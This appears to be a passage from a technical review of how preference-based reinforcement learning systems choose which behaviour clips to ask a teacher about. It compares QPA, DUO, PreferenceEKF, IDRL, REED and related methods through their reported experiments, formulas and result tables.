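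A cleaner test varies only the pool that queries are drawn from. The team modified the full QPA system to take 20% or 50% of its queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the walking robots fell. QPA has only one reward model and picks queries at random, so disagreement plays no part in this result. This is the best evidence that recent behaviour makes better queries, but it may exaggerate the benefit for other systems. QPA's agent does half its training on the latest trajectories, so labels on older ones are less useful to it than to PEBBLE's agent.

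The comparisons so far line up like this:

| Experiment | One condition | The other condition |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE against QPA | Disagreement, large pool | Uniform, recent behaviour |
| Mixed queries in QPA | Uniform, partly from the whole buffer | Uniform, recent behaviour |
| The 2017 ablation | Disagreement, current behaviour | Uniform, current behaviour |

Only the comparison in the last row tests whether disagreement adds anything once the pool is recent. Hu and colleagues note that on-policy systems don't suffer from misalignment, because their queries come from current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system was on-policy, so misalignment can't explain its weak results, in which disagreement sampling helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Misalignment also doesn't explain why disagreement beat uniform sampling on Quadruped in 2021, when the pool contained plenty of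 old behaviour. It is better seen as a reason why PEBBLE's queries, whether chosen by disagreement or uniformly, were less useful than they could have been.

QPA's results don't show whether choosing the uncertain pairs among the recent ones would have improved it further. The team tried pools of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. On Quadruped-run, 50 brought no benefit, as the theory predicts, but 5 wasn't reliably better than 10. The team thinks this is because two segments from a very small pool tend to look alike, so comparing them gives the reward model little information. A selection rule that avoids such pairs could therefore help even when every clip is recent.

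### DUO, step by step

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) returned to choosing queries by uncertainty, this time from a pool of recent behaviour. The name stands for diverse, uncertain, on-policy. The system first finds behaviour relevant to the current policy, then picks the uncertain pairs, and finally removes repetitive ones.

The starting point is a score for how likely each stored trajectory is under the current policy,

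$$O(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the current policy gives to the action taken at step $t$. DUO then measures how many standard deviations each score lies above the average for the buffer. A trajectory's chance of selection is proportional to that number, and trajectories at or below the average have no chance.

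If five trajectories have scores of −900, −800, −700, −600 and −500, the average is −700 and the standard deviation is about 141. Only the last two are above average, by 0.71 and 1.41 standard deviations, so DUO picks them with probabilities of one third and two thirds.

DUO can reuse an old trajectory if the agent would still behave that way, which QPA can't do because it cuts off trajectories by age. DUO's filter is also much less strict. If the scores spread evenly around their average, half of the buffer stays eligible, while QPA keeps ten trajectories however many the buffer holds. As a side effect, DUO's score favours predictable stretches of behaviour over ones where the agent is still trying alternatives, because a policy gives higher probabilities to its actions in states where it nearly always does the same thing.

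DUO cuts random segments from the chosen trajectories and pairs them. It then drops every pair for which all the reward models predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted preference. In the earlier example with three reward models, the gaps are 0 for pair A, 0.8 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.24 for D. DUO drops D before the ranking because all three models predict that the second segment will win, even though information gain ranked D above C.

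Feng and colleagues chose the gap because it suits small ensembles and has a theoretical basis as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In practice, DUO's uncertainty step is close to the 2017 disagreement rule applied to a better pool. With three models, the variance of the predictions always lies between one sixth and two ninths of the squared gap, so the two measures can rank two pairs differently only if their gaps are within about 15% of each other. The filter for unanimous predictions also changes little at the top of the ranking, because any gap above 0.5 means that the models disagree about the winner.

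Finally, DUO filters out near-copies among the remaining pairs. It represents each pair as a list of numbers, the predicted reward of the second segment minus that of the first at each time step. It groups similar lists with k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into $k$ groups around $k$ centres, and sends the teacher the pair nearest to each centre. It sets $k$ with the elbow method, adding groups until another one no longer brings the points much closer to their centres. If the uncertain pairs are mostly near-copies, the teacher gets only a few queries and the rest of the budget stays available for later sessions.

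### DUO's results

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with QPA, PEBBLE, SURF and two other extensions of PEBBLE, using a scripted teacher and five runs per condition.

| Task | Label budget | Result for DUO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 200 | Best |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | Slightly behind QPA |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | Best, close to training on the true reward |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | Best |
| Drawer Open | 4,000 | Best |
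| Window Open | 400 | Best |
| Door Open | 4,000 | Same final level as the others, but faster |

On Door Open, DUO used about 2,760 queries, while the other systems used almost their whole budget. That budget is 4,000 in the chart but 5,000 in the text, so DUO used either 31% or 45% fewer queries than the budget allowed. With half the labels (500 on Quadruped-walk and 2,000 on Drawer Open), DUO still beat most of the other systems by a clear margin.

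DUO varies the number of queries per session, so its labels last longer, and an agent may benefit simply from having a teacher later in training. The team checked this on Quadruped-walk by stretching the other systems' schedules to a similar length. All of them improved, but DUO stayed ahead. The improvement fits the argument for asking about current behaviour, because a longer schedule lets the teacher judge behaviour that the agent hadn't yet learned when the old schedule ended. In *B-Pref*, enlarging or shrinking the first session had made little difference in most tasks, but those changes moved labels around within the schedule rather than extending it.

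On Quadruped-walk, DUO beat the other systems with all of *B-Pref*'s imperfect teachers except the Mistake teacher, with which QPA did slightly better. The results on Walker-walk were similar. A rule that chooses uncertain pairs may be more vulnerable to wrong answers because it relies more on each label, but QPA and DUO differ in too many ways to attribute QPA's advantage here to the queries.

In a small test, one user who knew the task answered 150 queries to teach the four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. After training, the DUO agent succeeded in all ten attempts, while the PEBBLE agent could hardly stand up. This shows that DUO can work with a person, but it adds little evidence about selection rules because the test had only one training run per system and did not include random queries.

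### What the uncertainty step contributes

DUO beats PEBBLE and QPA, but these results don't show whether it needs uncertainty, because DUO differs from PEBBLE in three steps and from QPA in the training method as well. Feng and colleagues therefore removed DUO's components one at a time on several tasks. They conclude that every component has "a positive influence on the final performance" and that the components work better together than their separate effects would suggest.

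This addresses the question QPA left open. If a version without the uncertainty step does worse than the full system, then selecting uncertain pairs helps even after the system has restricted itself to relevant behaviour and removed near-copies. This is the most direct evidence on using disagreement within recent experience since the mixed results of 2017, and it supports the practice. However, the paper's summary doesn't rank the three steps or quantify their effects, so the result supports a gain of unknown size. With five runs per condition, a small gain could also be due to chance.

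The comparison with QPA gives some indirect evidence that DUO's choice of queries helps. QPA picks queries at random from recent behaviour, and is also helped by hybrid replay and 20 snippet pairs per label. DUO keeps PEBBLE's general design and changes only how it generates and selects queries, yet it finished ahead of QPA on five of seven tasks and learned faster on a sixth. If its choice of queries were no better than random, its advantage would have to come from its three reward models, its longer schedule or its different way of finding relevant trajectories. The results with stretched schedules make the longer schedule a less likely explanation on Quadruped-walk. The other two remain possible, and QPA won on Cheetah-run with random recent queries.

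A team could settle this by adding one condition to existing code. The experiment would compare QPA with three reward models, choosing queries from its ten latest trajectories by how much the models disagree, to the same system choosing queries at random.

### Near-copies, and why clustering helped this time

Coverage-based rules brought no gain in *B-Pref*, not even the two that selected for uncertainty first, as DUO does. DUO's positive result therefore needs some explaining.

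The systems differ most obviously in how they measure similarity. *B-Pref*'s rules compared raw states. Feng and colleagues point out that trajectories can have very different raw states and still be equally bad, so a rule that selects for varied states may produce queries about many different ways of falling over. DUO uses one number per step, the predicted difference in reward. If the reward model assigns about equally low reward to all the falls, two pairs that each compare different kinds of fall will look similar by this measure, and DUO will select one of them.

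However, DUO can treat different questions as the same one. Suppose the reward model scores walking slightly above hopping, and standing above crouching by the same amount. The two comparisons produce nearly the same list of numbers, so DUO may drop one, even though the teacher's answer to the other wouldn't settle it. The team accepts that this list may miss some features of the behaviour. It also depends on a reward model that has had little training in the early sessions. Like *B-Pref*'s measure, it treats a pair as a different question if the two clips swap places, because every difference changes sign.

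The second difference is that DUO makes fewer queries when it filters out near-copies, and keeps the unused labels for later. *B-Pref*'s rules had to fill a batch of fixed size, so they could only replace a near-copy with another query from the same moment in training. Longer schedules improved every system's performance on Quadruped-walk, so part of the benefit of clustering may come from making the labels last longer. Removing the clustering step would then lower DUO's performance both by letting near-copies through and by using up the labels sooner. Consistent with this, doubling the maximum batch on Quadruped-walk and Sweep Into left DUO's final performance about the same, because the clustering determined the number of queries.

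More sophisticated ways to build a varied batch include k-medoids clustering and determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that make similar items unlikely to appear together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes both and notes that such batches are rare in practice because finding the best one is computationally intractable. DUO's approach takes less computation because it only clusters pairs that have already passed the uncertainty step.

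### Could recent behaviour leave blind spots?

An agent that only asks the teacher to compare examples of its current behavior may never learn that the teacher would prefer something else. Suppose a robot has learned to shuffle forward. If every query compares one shuffle with another, the reward model becomes very precise about shuffling and the robot becomes very good at it, but nothing in this process would lead the robot to walk.

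Hu and colleagues respond to this objection by distinguishing exploration by the agent from exploration through queries. The agent should try new things, and soft actor-critic already encourages this by rewarding varied actions. Performance suffered when they removed that incentive from QPA. They argue that queries about old behaviour are a poor substitute because they find high-reward segments only by chance. If the agent finds something better, the new behaviour enters the recent pool and the teacher soon sees it.

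This answers the argument for asking about the past but not the example of the shuffling robot. Varying each action a little produces many slightly different shuffles, and the agent may need a long series of coordinated changes before its movement looks like a step. The reply also depends on a continuing supply of labels. On Quadruped, QPA at first learned faster than an agent with the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ran out. A reward model that is accurate only around one stage of training helps little in the next. When the teacher kept answering throughout training, QPA often learned faster than the agent with the true reward, and on Quadruped-run it reached higher scores.

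Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, argue that QPA is overly exploitative and can trap an agent in a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change would improve. Their system trains several agents at once on one shared reward model. One agent, the anchor, only maximizes the learned reward. Each of the others also earns a bonus for visiting states from which a separate network can identify it. An agent gets this bonus only while its return stays above a set fraction of the anchor's, so the agents visit different states without drifting into useless behaviour. The teacher then compares segments from different agents.

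PB² draws all its queries from current policies, as QPA does, but uses several policies instead of one. Both teams therefore agree that queries shouldn't come from the older experience in the replay buffer, but they disagree on whether a single agent produces enough variety. Driss and colleagues report that their system explores preferences better than single agents and is much more robust when the teacher makes errors on similar trajectories. *PB²* also describes a compromise from 2024, proximal policy exploration, which sends the agent towards unfamiliar behaviour near its current policy and mixes queries about that behaviour with queries about familiar behaviour.

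In one experiment, Driss and colleagues removed the bonus and gave each agent its own reward model from a standard ensemble, so that differences among the agents would reflect the ensemble's uncertainty. This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which a learner acts on one random draw from its posterior. The agents hardly differed, and the system performed about as well as QPA, which doesn't model uncertainty. On a navigation map, the reward models looked very similar and the agents' paths largely overlapped. Driss and colleagues conclude that such ensembles approximate the posterior poorly.

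If so, a recent pool contains less disagreement to sample than DUO's results suggest. Both findings can be true, however, because several reward models may lead their agents to the same corner of a map and still disagree about which of two paths into it is better. Thompson sampling needs the models to rate different behaviour highest, while disagreement sampling needs them to differ only on some of the pairs in the pool. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using the ensemble to generate new behaviour than against using it to choose among clips.

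### QPA in other hands

QPA did much worse in a test by another group. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *SENIOR* on six robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. Their version of PEBBLE picked queries by entropy sampling. The table shows success rates after a million time steps.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 250 | 82% | 90% |
| Handle Press | 250 | 42% | 80% |
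| Window Open | 250 | 20% | 36% |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52% | 28% |
| Window Close | 250 | 60% | 26% |
| Average | | 53% | 53% |

QPA did clearly better than PEBBLE on Handle Press, clearly worse on Window Close, and no better overall. Each task's score is an average of five runs, so a single run that fails completely can change it by up to 20 points, and even the largest gaps could be due to two runs. The average over six tasks is steadier, and it shows no sign of the advantage that Hu and colleagues reported. Their own leads on the arm were small and uncertain, even though they used two to three times as many labels on the two tasks that both teams tested. The evidence for QPA is therefore strong on Walker but weak on the arm.

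The difference may come from how the tasks reward progress. A walking robot's recent attempts usually include some that are better than others. An arm that hasn't yet found the window handle keeps reaching without success, so recent clips give the teacher little to choose between. Ni and colleagues sample pairs from the whole replay buffer and keep those in which the arm moves a lot, and in different directions. Adding this method and a new exploration bonus to PEBBLE raised the average success rate to 86%. In an ablation on a related system, the new queries also helped without the bonus. At least on these tasks, old behaviour can evidently make good queries if the rule picks the right parts of it.

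*Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the likelihood idea but argues that it is not enough by itself. It warns that when queries are chosen only to match the current policy, the agent gets overly localized guidance, the reward model overfits to the early labels, and the agent overestimates the value of its actions. The paper's system, PoLiCER, therefore occasionally resets the reward model and the value estimates, using the agent's own value estimates to decide when. It consistently outperformed earlier systems on walking robots and the robot arm. Clarke had found a similar benefit on CartPole from retraining the reward model from scratch.

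## Information gain with better approximate posteriors

Driss and colleagues concluded that ensembles approximate the posterior poorly. That could explain why choosing queries by uncertainty so often disappoints, and better uncertainty estimates might lead to better queries. Another possible explanation is that most systems seek the wrong information, because learning more about the reward doesn't always help the agent choose what to do. Researchers have built systems to fix each problem, and their experiments give some idea of how much each one matters.

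### Tracking the reward model with a Kalman filter

Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF replaces the ensemble with a single Gaussian distribution over reward models. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers developed for tracking things like a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate and a covariance matrix, which describes the uncertainty around that estimate, and updates both after each measurement. In PreferenceEKF, the filter estimates the reward model's weights and treats each label as a measurement.

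Their reward model has two hidden layers of 64 units. For a robot described by 17 numbers, that makes about 5,400 weights, and the covariance matrix would need 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF therefore tracks only 200 directions in which the weights can move, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. It finds these directions before active learning starts:

1. The reward model trains on 8 labelled pairs for 420 steps of gradient descent.
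2. The system discards the first 20 versions of the weights and keeps every other one after that, which leaves 200.
3. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, extracts the main directions in which the weights moved.

Every reward model the system considers then has weights $\theta = \theta_* + Az$. Here $\theta_*$ is the last version from the warm-up, the columns of $A$ are the directions, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. The filter keeps a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ for $z$. For a single yes-or-no label $y$ and a predicted probability $P$, the update is

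$$H = P(1-P)\,\nabla_z\big[R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2)\big], \qquad K = \frac{\Sigma H^\top}{H\Sigma H^\top + v},$$

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y-P), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K H \Sigma.$$

$H$ measures how much the prediction changes as $z$ changes, $v$ is the assumed noise in the label (0.07 in the experiments), and $K$ sets how far the label moves the estimate. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 and the variance of that prediction, $H\Sigma H^\top$, is 0.03. If the teacher prefers the first segment, the prediction moves $0.03/(0.03+0.07) = 30\%$ of the way to 1, to about 0.65, and its variance falls to 0.021.

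The factor $P(1-P)$ makes the updates much smaller when the model is confident. With the same uncertainty about the rewards but a prediction of 0.95, a contradictory answer would lower the prediction only to about 0.94 in one pass. The system makes five passes per label, recalculating $H$ each time, but the small updates may still limit what it learns from surprising answers. Such answers are why information gain sometimes favours pairs like D in the earlier example with three reward models.

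To choose a query, PreferenceEKF draws 100 values of $z$ from the Gaussian, turns each into a complete reward model, and applies the usual information-gain formula to the models' predictions. An ensemble of that size would require training 100 networks.

### Sixty labels, one at a time

Zhou and Biyik tested the system on 12 datasets of recorded behaviour from D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. The datasets cover running and hopping robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. After the 8 warm-up labels, each method chose 60 queries from a fixed pool of 150,000 pairs. They ran each condition 12 times, with a scripted teacher that answered roughly 5–15% of queries incorrectly.

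This was a favourable test for active selection. The large pool offered many queries to choose from, and asking one at a time avoided batches of near-duplicates. The teacher's errors should also have given information gain an advantage over entropy sampling.

The comparison included four other approximate posteriors. Dropout and an ensemble of five networks were the two familiar ones. The Laplace approximation trains one network and fits a Gaussian around its weights, using the curvature of the loss to set the width. Last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) trains most of the network normally, then uses a slow but accurate sampling method on the final layer.

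Zhou and Biyik measured the average log-likelihood of the teacher's answers on 3,000 unseen pairs. A model that always predicts 50:50 scores −0.69 and a perfect one scores 0. For their significance tests, they used the normalized area under the learning curve, which also rewards learning early. The table shows how much each method gained from choosing queries by information gain instead of sampling them uniformly.

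| Approximate posterior | Gain from selection | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | +0.12 | <0.001 |
| Laplace | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | +0.03 | <0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble's result is strong evidence that choosing by uncertainty can yield useful queries for a neural reward model. But PreferenceEKF, which was supposed to make selection work better, gained almost nothing from active selection. Zhou and Biyik conclude that its active and random versions perform about equally well. An appendix states that every method's active version beat its random version under information gain, which contradicts their tests.

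### How much came from the posterior

With information gain, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05. Together with the improvements above, this gives the performance of all four combinations of posterior and selection rule relative to an ensemble with uniform sampling.

| | Uniform sampling | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0 | +0.12 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.16 | +0.17 |

Changing the posterior while keeping the same query-selection rule raised the score by 0.16, and then changing the rule added only 0.01. PreferenceEKF with random queries also did better than the ensemble with actively chosen ones. The main comparison between active PreferenceEKF and rival active methods therefore mostly measures how well each method learns from whatever labels it gets.

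The 0.16 may not come from better estimates of uncertainty either. PreferenceEKF was often well ahead before the first selected query. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the rival networks had overfitted the 8 warm-up labels, while PreferenceEKF used those labels mainly to find the subspace. A model that starts with poor predictions also has more to gain from good queries, which may be why selection helped the ensemble so much.

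The ensemble's small size probably hurt its performance too. In a separate test with three runs per condition, the final log-likelihood with five models was −0.52 for the ensemble and −0.22 for PreferenceEKF. With 100 models, they were −0.31 and −0.26. The ensemble didn't improve steadily as it grew, so these figures are noisy. When every method in the main comparison used five models, PreferenceEKF still performed best.

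The choice of rule also mattered. With disagreement or entropy sampling, neither PreferenceEKF nor MCMC did better than with random queries. Across all methods, information gain worked best, followed by disagreement and then entropy, as one would expect with a teacher that makes mistakes. Zhou and Biyik plot learning curves for individual tasks but give no table of scores. With information gain, PreferenceEKF matched or beat the other methods on all 12 tasks. With disagreement, it did much worse on two of them, a large maze and pen-twirling data from a human operator.

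### Cheaper reward models, similar agents

PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage is speed. A run took 12.1 minutes with information gain and 9.9 with uniform sampling. The ensemble took roughly five times as long, the Laplace approximation almost six hours, and MCMC 13 hours with information gain. MCMC's predictions were about as good as PreferenceEKF's. PreferenceEKF is fast because it processes each new label once, while the other methods retrain on all the labels so far. It needs careful tuning because its performance was sensitive to all the noise settings.

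Better predictions made little difference to the agents' performance. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards with an offline learner, using five runs per condition. Averaged over the 12 tasks, the policies performed about equally well regardless of which method produced the reward model, and they matched or came slightly below policies trained on the true reward. Shin and colleagues, using ensembles and dropout, had found a similar gap between reward accuracy and agent performance.

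With crowd-sourced human labels, none of the five methods did better with active selection than with random queries, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik think the annotators had different preferences, which a single Gaussian can't represent. In three tasks with camera images, active selection seemed to improve PreferenceEKF overall, though the effect varied by task. Those reward models started with 150 labelled pairs instead of 8.

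### Information about which policy is best

The other explanation concerns what the system tries to learn. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only one of two routes. Both pass a cherry, neither reaches a pear, and they differ only in whether the robot collects an apple or some corn. A system that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four foods, but only the person's tastes for apples and corn affect which route is better.

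The IDRL method keeps a set of candidate policies that could plausibly be the best. It finds the two whose difference in expected return is most uncertain, then picks the query that gives the most information about that difference. This is much closer to the expected value of information than ordinary information gain is, without training a new agent for every possible answer.

The deep learning version trains a reward network on comparisons and treats its 64 final weights as uncertain. A Laplace approximation gives these weights a Gaussian posterior with covariance $\Sigma$. The network's last hidden layer describes each moment of behaviour by 64 features. Let $v$ be the difference between the two policies' expected feature totals, and let $d$ be the difference between the two segments' totals. The variance of the difference in return is $v^\top \Sigma v$, and a label is expected to reduce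 it by

$$\frac{P(1-P)\,(v^\top \Sigma d)^2}{1 + P(1-P)\, d^\top \Sigma d}.$$

A query has no value by this measure if $v^\top \Sigma d$ is zero, even if it would reveal a lot about the rest of the reward. Suppose there are two features whose weights are independent, each with variance 1, and the policies differ by one unit of the first feature. A query whose segments differ by two units of the second feature gives more information about the reward than one whose segments differ by one unit of the first. But if the predicted preference probability is 0.5 for both queries, the first-feature query reduces the variance of the difference in return by 0.2, while the second-feature query doesn't reduce it.

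Lindner and colleagues compared IDRL with uniform sampling and ordinary information gain on eight MuJoCo tasks, running each condition five times. A scripted teacher gave each agent 1,400 labels, 350 of them before training. Averaged over the tasks, IDRL learned good policies significantly faster than either alternative. But while IDRL was clearly better on Hopper, it was about level on Walker2d and worse than uniform sampling on HalfCheetah, even though HalfCheetah was the only task they had used for tuning.

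Part of IDRL's average advantage may come from its candidate queries, which it drew from the current policy and three candidate policies, while the other rules drew theirs only from the current policy. A version of IDRL limited to the current policy usually did worse than the full version, but it did better on Swimmer. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation between results comes from which queries were available. All the rules drew on current policies, so query-policy misalignment can't explain the differences.

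Training the three extra policies increased computing time from about 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, 1,400 labels take a teacher one to two hours. IDRL would use 60 more hours of computing to save part of that time, which makes sense only if the teacher's time is very expensive.

An experiment with a simpler reward model supports the argument more strongly. A swimming robot or a four-legged "ant" had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the reward was a weighted sum of 39 features. The teacher rated clips numerically instead of comparing them. The table shows regret, which is how far the agent's return fell short of what it could have earned, after 20 ratings.

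| Selection rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing queries for information about the whole reward did slightly worse than choosing them at random, while choosing them for information about the best policy removed most of the regret. IDRL first queried the start of the corridor, then moved on as the agent learned to travel further. Its reward function was no more accurate overall. On these tasks, targeting the whole reward instead of the best policy explains the disappointing results well. The mixed results on MuJoCo suggest that the benefit is harder to obtain when a neural network also has to learn the features and the candidate policies take millions of steps to train.

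### UBP2 and the optimistic query

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty both to explore and to choose queries. Its agent learns a model of the environment and plans by predicting the outcomes of different actions. The planner adds a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the long-term value of each plan. When the agent needs labels, it scores a pair by the ensemble's average predicted probability that the first segment will be preferred, plus the standard deviation of those predictions.

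Nabail and colleagues describe this as favouring pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. The formula in their published algorithm doesn't match that description, because the probability depends on the gap between the two segments' rewards, not on how high those rewards are. Two segments with equal rewards average 0.5, whether both are excellent or both are terrible. If all the models give the first segment a 0.99 chance of winning, the pair scores 0.99 although the answer is almost certain. Pair B from the earlier example, on which the models disagree most, scores only 0.83.

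The score also depends on the order of the clips, although swapping them doesn't change the question. Pair D scores 0.20 as written, the lowest of the four pairs. Swapping its clips changes the predictions to 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75 and raises the score to 1.02, the highest.

The system nevertheless did well on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 labels. The ablation turned off parts of the system and ran each reduced version five times. The scores are success rates averaged over training, so faster learning raises them.

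| Planner's uncertainty bonuses | Optimistic query rule | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All on | On | 76.1% |
| All on | Off | 69.3% |
| All off | Off | 62.6% |
| All off | On | Not tested |

The first two rows show the effect of the query rule alone, but only in an agent that already explores with all three bonuses. Average success was higher with the rule on all ten tasks. More than a third of the total gain came from one task, Sweep Into, where success rose from 11% to 36%. Results on that task were erratic, and two other versions with the same query rule reached only 4% and 15%. Without Sweep Into, the average gain is about 4.6 points.

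This ablation doesn't show whether the rule would help without the planner's bonuses. The planner determines what behaviour enters the pool, so the rule and the bonuses may depend on each other. Nabail and colleagues also say only that the reduced version has optimistic selection disabled, without naming the rule that replaced it. Optimistic selection changes the pool as well as the score, since it ranks pairs from the whole replay buffer instead of a local batch.

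In a separate comparison on harder tasks, the optimistic rule beat both disagreement and entropy sampling. Entropy sampling did worst on Door Open, with an average success rate of 0.1%. These results are useful evidence about the score, but they don't compare the optimistic rule with uniform sampling.

### Rewards built from a few features

Information gain has worked much better when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Zhou and Biyik call it the state of the art for such low-dimensional rewards. With eight weights, a computer can sample from the posterior directly and update it after every answer, without retraining a network. In a driving simulator where the reward had only a few features, Lindner and colleagues found little difference between ordinary information gain and IDRL, so the choice of target mattered much less than in the corridor.

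The quality of the posterior can still matter a great deal in this setting. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot arm that first learns from demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. A teacher showing it how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to the cup's distance from a person. The robot can then become confident about a preference the teacher never meant to express.

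They divided the eight features in each scene into three groups and gave each a different prior, which is the robot's distribution over feature weights before any comparisons. The prior kept what the robot had learned about features the teacher had demonstrated well. It was flat for relevant features the teacher had neglected, giving every weight equal probability, and it kept the weights close to zero for features that a language model classified as irrelevant. The robot then chose its queries by information gain.

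This improved the reward of the robot's chosen behaviour by up to 30.8% over what Merker and colleagues call standard active learning. That baseline also chose queries by information gain but started from the uncorrected posterior, so the 30.8% measures the value of a better prior, not of active selection over random queries. The figure comes from the most favourable case, after four queries in one of 20 configurations. Averaged over all 20, with five runs each, the gain was 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. Merker and colleagues plotted a random baseline but gave no numerical scores for it.

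In a study with 12 people, the corrected prior also improved the learned reward after ten queries per task. Telling people which feature the robot was unsure about helped as well, and the two together helped most. Every condition again used information gain.

Another baseline kept the uncorrected posterior but chose queries only for information about the neglected features. It learned more slowly than the corrected prior, so asking about the right features was less effective than also removing the robot's mistaken confidence about them. An ensemble is similarly overconfident when its members all make the same mistake. With eight named features, a designer can find the mistaken belief and reset it, but this is harder in a neural reward model, whose weights aren't named.

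## Other ways to save labels

PreferenceEKF gained far more from learning better from its labels than from its choice of queries. Several other teams have also tried to get more out of each label without changing how the system picks its queries. Comparing their gains with those from query selection helps show how much selection matters, although few experiments measure both in the same system.

### Longer clips or better-chosen ones

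One example is an appendix to *LEMUR*, in which Adikari, Peng and colleagues train agents to serve several teachers who want different things. In their version of Cheetah, one teacher prefers a fast robot and the other a slow one that saves energy. The system learns a separate reward model for each teacher and trains six policies that balance the two rewards differently.

The team compared uniform sampling with entropy sampling from a pool ten times larger than the number of queries needed. Entropy sampling stayed slightly ahead over five runs of each. In a second test, also with five runs, they gave each teacher 300 queries and compared clips of 50, 35 and 1 time steps. Agents with shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, and agents with 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. The team judged that clip length mattered more than query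 selection, which fits the 2017 result on single time steps. They plotted both effects but didn't report scores for either.

The length test was the more extreme of the two, since a 50-step clip contains fifty times as much behaviour as a single step. Lengthening clips seems to stop helping at some point. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, found that PEBBLE and their own system performed about as well with 50-step clips as with 200-step ones. Longer clips give the reward model more steps to spread each label over, and they take people longer to watch. When Adikari and colleagues acted as teachers, each judged 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under half an hour, or less than nine seconds per pair.

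Selection could do little to help in this system. Every query came from a pool of 100,000 exploration steps that the agent had completed before the first label, so neither rule could select the policies' current behaviour. At the default budget of 3,900 queries, uniform sampling shows each teacher 390,000 steps, almost four times the size of the pool. The reported score is also each teacher's best return from any of the six policies over recent episodes, and taking a maximum may hide failures that better queries would have prevented. The small gain is therefore good evidence about LEMUR on this one task, but weak evidence about selection from a growing replay buffer.

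### Learning the dynamics without labels

A much larger saving comes from experience that nobody has labelled. With 50 labels on Walker, the teacher sees at most 5,000 time steps of a 500,000-step run. An ordinary reward model learns from those 5,000 steps and ignores the rest. Metcalf and colleagues use the rest to teach the reward model how the environment responds to actions. Their method, REED (rewards encoding environment dynamics), works as follows:

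1. One network encodes the robot's state as a short list of numbers, and another encodes its action. A third combines the two codes into one.
2. From the combined code, a small network predicts the code of the next state.
3. Training adjusts the networks so that the prediction matches the code of the state that really followed. This needs no labels, so it can use every step in the replay buffer.
4. A final layer turns the combined code into a reward, and the system trains this on the teacher's labels in the usual way.

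The system repeats the unlabelled training before each round of queries. Two actions that lead to similar results should end up with similar codes, so a label about one also informs the reward model's prediction for the other.

The third step has two versions. The distillation version maximizes the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual codes, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. It can fail by giving every state the same code, so the codes match perfectly but don't distinguish between states. The contrastive version avoids this by making the network pick the true next state from among other states.

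The table shows normalized returns averaged over training, from ten runs with a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes. A score above 1 means the agent did better over the whole run than one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With REED, distillation | With REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
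| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Metcalf and colleagues say that REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500 on all three tasks. Their table supports this only for the distillation version of REED on Quadruped. On Walker and Cheetah, REED with 50 labels scores slightly below PEBBLE with 500. They also say in the abstract that REED reaches 83% of the true-reward agent's performance with 50 labels on Quadruped. In the table, that score is for Meta-Reward-Net, a competing method that uses the agent's performance to help train the reward model.

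REED's results at other label budgets support a smaller saving, but it still needed at most a quarter of PEBBLE's labels on both Walker and Quadruped. On Walker, the contrastive version of REED scored 0.85 with 250 labels, and PEBBLE needed 1,000 to match it. On Quadruped, REED scored 1.1 with 500 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.94 with 2,000.

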